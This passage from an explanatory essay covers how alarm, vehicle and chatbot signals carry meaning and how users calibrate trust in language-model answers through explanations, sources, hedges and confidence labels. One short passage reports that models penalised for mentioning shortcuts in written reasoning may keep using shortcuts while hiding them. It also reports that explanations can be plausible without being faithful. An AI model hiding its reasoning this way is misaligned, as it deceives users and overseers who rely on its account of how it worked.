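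The experiment did not use the standard's eight melodies, and the participants were not experienced clinicians. The paper also discloses that Edworthy led the research that produced the new sounds. The experiment's results still agree with the earlier studies the paper cites, and the advantage may be larger when staff have to distinguish more than three alarms.

Hospitals have been slow to adopt the new sounds. Edworthy and colleagues say that one barrier is that users expect alarms to sound a certain way. The change may still be easier than Shiffrin and Schneider's reversal, in which participants struggled because old targets became distractors. A bubbling sound has no earlier meaning as an alarm for nurses to unlearn. Assigning the old melodies to different problems would have been much riskier.

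Some spoken alarms have outperformed auditory icons. The standards committees did not adopt spoken alarms, partly because they would have had to choose a language and partly because patients and visitors would have understood every message.

### Standard signals for automated vehicles

Pedestrians need a common standard even more than nurses do, because they meet vehicles from many companies, usually without training. In two designs already tested on pedestrians, a pulsing band meant that the vehicle would yield, but in a third, a blinking word meant that it was about to drive off. Each signal might work on its own, but someone who learned one could misread the other.

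In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) examined whether designers are moving towards shared signals. They analysed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025, along with patents, concept vehicles, deployed vehicles and regulations. By 2020, researchers and companies had proposed at least 70 designs, including light bars, projected crossings and robotic eyes.

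Tran and colleagues found growing agreement on using simple visual cues to show what the vehicle is about to do. Researchers still disagree about how to implement these cues and whether vehicles need displays at all. The disagreement may come partly from how the displays are tested. According to work the review cites, virtual reality experiments tend to find clear benefits, while tests with physical prototypes give more mixed results.

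Far fewer designs have reached the road. Waymo has tested a display on the roofs of its cars, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself. Most automated vehicles operating in China appear to have no dedicated display. Tran and colleagues describe the Waymo and Mercedes designs as choices made by individual companies rather than the result of a common standard. Regulation limits the options further to a minimal set of permitted signals, although binding rules are still rare.

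This narrowing probably helps keep meanings stable. Pedestrians can learn two or three signals from ordinary experience, but not 70. However, the Mercedes lights show the car's current state, while researchers favour signals that show what the car is about to do, and pedestrians may mistake one for the other.

Agreement among publications is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because researchers often build on each other's designs. Tran and colleagues could not combine the results in a meta-analysis, partly because studies used the same name for measures that they defined differently. Researchers need to define their terms consistently before they can establish which signals work best.

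### Grudin's case against consistency

Designers can also take consistency too far. Jonathan Grudin argued in *The case against user interface consistency* (1989) that consistency is an unreliable guide and that designers should study how people work instead. Norman's online post *consistency* (1989) includes Grudin's summary of the argument.

Grudin's first objection is that an interface can be consistent in many different ways. A designer who needs to abbreviate two dozen commands could always cut off the end of the word, always remove the vowels or always use a single letter. All three rules are consistent, and the best one depends on what users do with the commands.

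His second objection is that the consistent choice is sometimes worse. A proposed international standard would have placed the arithmetic keys across the top of a numeric keypad as plus, minus, times, divide, because people learn them in that order. But people who enter numbers mostly use zero, Enter and plus, and this layout would put plus as far as possible from the other two. The usual position, just above Enter, suits the hand better.

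Grudin also warned that developers often make an interface consistent with the program's structure, which may conflict with how users think about the task. He thought "be consistent" was a good rule only for designers who know relatively little about their users. Norman, more mildly, held that consistency is one good rule among several and should sometimes give way to a more important one.

*Consistency vs. Multiplicity in Interface Design* describes experiments that support part of Grudin's case. People who learned a single interface did better at first than people who learned three. After extended use, those who had learned three did better, because they could choose the interface that suited each task.

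None of this is a good argument for changing what a signal means. Grudin's examples concern how designers should choose names and arrange keys in the first place. A typist who has used his preferred keypad for years would still make mistakes if somebody swapped plus and Enter. In the multiple-interface experiments, people could choose an interface to suit the task, which a pilot can't do with a warning horn.

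His argument even helps explain what was wrong with the horn. Using one sound for serious problems is consistent in a sense, but it groups together events that require different actions from the pilot. Designers can vary an interface where people have time to look and choose, but they should keep meanings fixed where people act from habit.

### Updates that change behaviour behind the same interface

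A software update can change what a signal means without changing how it looks or sounds. Suppose an update lowers the threshold of the bearing alarm described earlier from high to middle. The share of alarms that are true would fall from 46 to 16 per cent, but the alarm would sound the same, so an operator who had learned how much to trust it would now trust it too much.

Trust based on long experience can also be slow to adjust when a system's reliability changes. Suppose a driver has seen lane-keeping succeed on 990 of 1,000 stretches of road and trusts it at 0.99. An update then reduces its reliability to 0.90. If the driver gives every outcome equal weight, another 100 stretches with 10 failures would lower trust only to 1,080/1,100, or about 0.98. Drivers who give more weight to failures or recent events would adjust faster, but would still have to experience failures first.

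Even an improvement can cause problems if it changes what the user should do. If lane-keeping used to switch off at sharp bends and now steers through them, a driver who grabs the wheel out of habit may steer against the system. If the driver then learns to let the car steer through sharp bends, driving an older car with the same icon becomes dangerous, because its lane-keeping still switches off there.

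Release notes alone are unlikely to solve this. Shiffrin and Schneider told their participants about the reversal, and new written procedures did not stop 737 crews from misreading the horn. Neither case involved a software update, so the evidence is indirect, but both suggest that people can know about a change and still respond in the old way.

A safer approach is to link each signal to the action the user should take. If an update makes the system faster or more accurate but users should still respond as before, the signal should stay the same. If the correct response has changed, the new behaviour needs a new signal, preferably one that had no meaning in the old version. Designers should not change icons with every minor update, because users would never get enough practice with any of them.

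Manufacturers could test an update on two groups in a simulator, one with long experience of the old version and one with none. If the experienced users do worse than the beginners, as Shiffrin and Schneider's participants did after the reversal, old habits are probably getting in the way.

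## Language model answers: explanations, sources and stated confidence

A chatbot gives its users even fewer signals with a fixed meaning than a cockpit gives pilots. An update can change how often the chatbot is right without changing how fluent its answers are, so users have to judge each answer largely from the answer itself.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The reply may contain an answer ("yes"), an explanation with population figures, links to sources, a confident or hesitant tone, and perhaps a label showing 85 per cent confidence. A reader may find it reassuring when these signals agree, even though they can share an error, like two displays wired to one sensor, because one model often produces everything except the linked pages.

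### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The questions were hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each one correctly. Theta was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and they never learned which answers were right.

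| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with answers shown on their own more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

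Participants agreed with Theta more often when it gave explanations, whether it was right or wrong. They also rated how well each response justified its answer. Without sources, the average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. This is partly because the team asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a fluent case for each. A reader who doesn't know the subject has little besides fluency to judge them by.

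Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they improved resolution. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants found the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time if they opened a link, even though the linked pages were usually accurate, compared with 24.2 per cent if they had links but ignored them and 19.5 per cent if they had no links. Participants opened a link in a quarter of the cases where Theta was wrong and gave sources, and those cases account for a little over half of the overall improvement. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway, so the links themselves may have contributed less than that share.

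The format that produces the most right answers depends on the chatbot's accuracy. When Theta was right half the time, participants answered 52.6 per cent of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5 per cent with both sources and an explanation. If people responded the same way to a chatbot that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would score 69.2 per cent with sources alone and 74.2 per cent with both. The two formats would do equally well at a chatbot accuracy of about 57 per cent. Current models are much more accurate than that on most everyday questions, which favours giving both. But people who saw both still accepted 77 per cent of the wrong answers, which a high total score can hide.

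These results also depend on the quality of the links. The team took them from a search engine built on a language model and found that all the pages were real and relevant. Made-up or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look better supported to the many people who never open them.

Before this experiment, the same team watched 16 people answer questions with the real ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. In 44 of 47 repeated tasks people gave the same final answer as before, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer. Repetition is weak evidence, because a model that has misinterpreted a question may well do so again.

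### Contradictions that warn the reader

Theta's explanations sometimes contradicted its answers. The wrong response to the Brazil question began with "yes" but put Brazil's population at about 213 million, roughly half its figure of about 430 million for South America. Another response ranked skin above the lungs for water content, but included figures of 64 per cent for skin and 83 per cent for lungs. A third described the platypus as the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs.

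Participants were most likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation was consistent. They agreed with 83.3 per cent of these answers, compared with about 73 per cent of wrong answers with no explanation and 69.7 per cent of those whose explanation contained a contradiction.

The contradictions arose naturally in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, rather than being assigned by Kim and colleagues. Explanations with and without contradictions therefore accompanied different questions, and those three questions may have been easier to work out. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject a right answer because of a slip in its supporting details. Each contradiction also revealed the correct answer. A reader who divided 213 by 430 learned both that something was wrong and what the correct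 answer was, whereas two conflicting dates for the same event would show only that something was wrong.

Even so, the result is a reason not to remove contradictions from a model's answers just to make them look consistent. If a developer had removed every detail that clashed with the opening claim, and people had then accepted those answers as often as the consistent ones, they would have accepted about 21 more of the 155 contradictory answers in this experiment. The answers would be no more accurate, and readers would have lost a useful warning. The developer should use the contradiction to recheck the claim or, failing that, show it to the reader. Kim and colleagues suggest software that detects and highlights contradictions, since people may miss one in a long or technical answer.

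### Explanations that don't show how the model decided

An explanation can give reasons why an answer is true or describe how the model arrived at it. Theta's explanations only gave reasons, but many people in the ChatGPT study took ChatGPT's explanations as at least a partly accurate account of how it had worked. Sources and step-by-step answers to mathematical questions encouraged this belief. Some participants who knew more about language models firmly rejected it.

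In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) defines plausibility as how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people, and faithfulness as how closely it reflects the model's decision process. An explanation can be very plausible without being faithful. Readers can judge plausibility themselves, but they usually can't check faithfulness, because that requires evidence about what happened inside the model.

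Training can make a model's written reasoning a less accurate account of how it reached its answer. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may keep taking shortcuts but stop mentioning them.

Ordinary users are safest treating an explanation as a list of further claims to check. The population figures in the Brazil answer were useful because a reader could compare them with each other and with a reference work, whether or not they influenced the model's choice of "yes".

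### Hedging in words

A model can signal doubt through its wording. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, the gap between people's confidence and the models' confidence narrowed.

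*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and others, 2024) found that first-person hedges made people less likely to agree with a system's answers and made their own answers more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong ones. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the hedges in this experiment as lowering acceptance without improving accuracy, which contradicts the result reported in the 2024 paper.

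Hedging makes a correct answer less persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge factual claims and matters of opinion before and after reading an AI response. The researchers wrote each response in a hesitant, neutral or very confident tone, with more or less supporting detail. On a scale from 0 to 100, beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after a hesitant response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after a very confident one. More detailed responses also moved beliefs further.

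The AI was always right about the factual claims, so in that half of the experiment the hesitant tone made people less likely to accept correct answers. The researchers varied the tone without regard to how certain each answer was, so the experiment can't show whether honest hedges help. It does suggest that a very assertive tone isn't the most persuasive, although the main tests compared the neutral and confident tones only with the hesitant one.

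Wu and colleagues also found that people misread whether the AI was for or against the claim in 9.8 per cent of cases. Tone made no clear difference, but people who had been less sure to begin with made this mistake more often. Designers should make sure that readers can tell what the answer is before adjusting its tone.

### Putting the hedge in the right place

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether hedges help people tell an AI's correct choices from its incorrect ones. They used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person described a piece and an AI model had to find it among 24 similar ones and place it. The person could not see the AI's board. They had 210 other people read the exchanges, decide whether the AI had chosen correctly, and say what they would do next.

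The AI was right only 36.4 per cent of the time, but its original messages gave little sign of this. They often repeated the instruction and reported that the piece was in place. Like the light at Three Mile Island, such messages showed what had been requested, not what had happened. The researchers compared them with versions that described the chosen piece, some with hedges. The last column of the table gives the share of moves that people would have handled correctly, by accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one.

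| AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| With a description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges on known errors | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Describing the piece helped because people could compare the description with the instruction, even though the AI sounded no less confident. Hedging about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones helped further. People then did about as well as another group who could see the board.

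But the researchers had to know the right answers to place those hedges. In the last version, they hedged whenever the model's own estimates showed high uncertainty, and the benefit disappeared. These hedges fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69 per cent were correctly placed. This was hardly better than placing them at random, since 64 per cent of all the moves were wrong. When a right move was hedged, acceptance dropped from 87 to 49 per cent.

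This is a harsh test of the idea because the model's estimates were no better than chance at distinguishing right from wrong moves in this study, though they did somewhat better over the full set of recordings. The experiment shows that badly placed hedges can cancel the benefit of a good description. It leaves open how well people would do with hedges from a model whose estimates were better at identifying its mistakes.

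Part of the difficulty is getting a usable confidence estimate from the model. A language model assigns a probability to each word or number it might write next. GPT-4.1's probabilities implied an average confidence of 97 per cent in its choice of piece, but it was right only 53 per cent of the time. When it was asked separately to spread its confidence over all the pieces, the average was 55 per cent. This was close to its actual accuracy, but the individual estimates only weakly separated right choices from wrong ones. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19 to 50 per cent but barely changed the model's stated uncertainty, because it usually placed high confidence in the wrong piece instead of dividing its confidence among several.

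Models also seldom expressed the uncertainty they had. GPT-4.1 responded to 3.5 per cent of instructions with a request for clarification, GPT-5.5 to 6.2 per cent and GPT-5 to 16.7 per cent. A question such as "do you mean the pink spiral or the pink star?" is more useful than a general hedge because the person can see what to clarify.

### What people think "85 per cent confident" means

A chatbot could instead state its confidence in a separate label. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight regular users of AI, aged 16 to 29, about such designs. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence level meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from its source. One person thought high confidence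 meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so the user wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

These readings can lead to different decisions. Suppose an answer about a medicine contains ten statements, each with an independent 85 per cent chance of being right. On average, 85 per cent of the statements will be right, but the chance that all ten are right is only about 20 per cent. A user who needs every statement to be true should check the answer, while one who believes the chatbot has already verified it will check nothing. Users interpret the label differently, and even one user's interpretation can change within an hour.

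The same team then tested several indicators on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong and came with a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble, source icons, source icons with a sentence about confidence, or nothing extra. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated it again.

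The confidence indicators had small effects. People shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. The difference between correct and incorrect answers was about the same, with average ratings of 3.78 and 3.63. Most of the interviewees had preferred percentages, but in the experiment people trusted a chatbot with a percentage slightly less than one with a simple label. Showing an indicator often made no measurable difference.

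In most of these designs, the indicator could contradict the tone of the answer. A reader who saw "Water every day" above a confidence of 30 per cent, for example, had to decide whether to believe the words or the number. In one design, the answer itself expressed the doubt, such as by adding that few sources gave the same instructions. Warren and colleagues found no reliable difference between designs, including this one, in how much low confidence reduced perceived accuracy. The small effect of a low percentage was therefore probably due less to the contradiction than to people paying little attention to any indicator.

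Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Overall, trust also fell further among people who had seen high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident mistake especially harshly. A simpler explanation for at least part of the larger drop is that high confidence had already raised trust, so it had further to fall.

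The experiment is large, but it measures only first impressions. Participants had no decisions to make and no links to open, and they couldn't tell from one screenshot whether a chatbot's stated confidence predicts its accuracy. Someone who had seen 50 answers marked "low" and found half of them wrong might treat the label very differently. In everyday use, though, people often never learn whether an answer was right, so they may have only the indicator to judge it by.

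### Checking in everyday use

In a separate survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, 96 per cent said they verified chatbots' answers at least some of the time, most commonly by looking things up online. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods. Most of Kim's participants never opened a link, which suggests that people may check less often than they say, although those participants had nothing at stake.

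Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used software to classify 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of real conversations. In about 369,000 of them, the user was responding to something that could be checked. The user asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of these and carried on in the rest. Some of those who carried on may have checked elsewhere, which the records would not show because they contain no clicks or web searches.

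The answers often sounded better supported than they were. The software detected references to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9 per cent of answers, but a web address in only 1.33 per cent. A small manual check found that about a third of the detected references were errors by the software. After correcting for this, roughly 16 answers still referred to an authority for every one that gave a web address. Some links that users saw may be missing from the saved records. But a phrase like "experts agree" gives readers nothing to check, and a company that counted such phrases as evidence would reward its model for sounding well sourced.

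Users checked answers slightly more often when the answers expressed uncertainty. Relative to accepting an answer, they were about 10 per cent more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation and 4 per cent more likely to dispute it. For example, if users checked 100 answers for every 700 they accepted when the answers expressed no uncertainty, they would check about 110 for every 700 when the answers did. The uncertain wording may not have caused this difference, because models may hedge more on questions that people would check anyway. The topic, the purpose of the conversation and how far it had gone predicted what users did next better than the features of the answer did.

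Finding a mistake doesn't always reduce trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false answers from ChatGPT. Of those who used such tools, 49 per cent said these errors had left their trust unchanged, 20 per cent reported a minor decrease and 31 per cent a significant loss. Some of those reporting a significant loss had not known about such errors and seem to have lost trust when they saw the example in the survey.

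These figures can't show who was well calibrated, because participants who already expected occasional errors had no reason to change their minds, unlike those who had thought ChatGPT infallible. Some participants also said that they trusted it less when the matter was important. One participant would trust its information fully if an error didn't matter, but only 70 to 80 per cent if it had to be right. A question's importance doesn't by itself make the answer less accurate, so it is sensible to keep the same estimate of accuracy and check important answers more.

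### Models that guess at different rates

Trust that is well calibrated for one chatbot may be wrong for another. When a model lacks the information to answer a question, it can decline to answer or guess, and models differ in how often they guess. One measure of guessing is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model either answers wrongly or declines to answer.

How often a model guesses determines how much a reader can infer from the fact that it answered. Suppose four models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing and differ only in how often they guess on the other 40.

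| Guessing rate | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 2 | 97% |
| 20% | 60 | 8 | 88% |
| 40% | 60 | 16 | 79% |
| 60% | 60 | 24 | 71% |

Someone who has used the first model for months has learned, correctly, that it is nearly always right when it answers. If they switch to the last model and keep accepting every answer, more than a quarter of the answers they accept will be wrong. Plain, fluent answers from the two models look the same but differ in reliability, just as an alarm sounds the same after its threshold changes but indicates a different level of risk.

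Real models also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly, so the guessing rate alone doesn't show which is best. A model that guesses often may still give more right answers in total, and a user who can check answers easily may prefer a guess to a refusal. The rate may also vary between subjects and tasks. A new user could roughly estimate it by asking a model a few dozen questions from a field they know well, including some with no answer, and counting how often it responds "I don't know".
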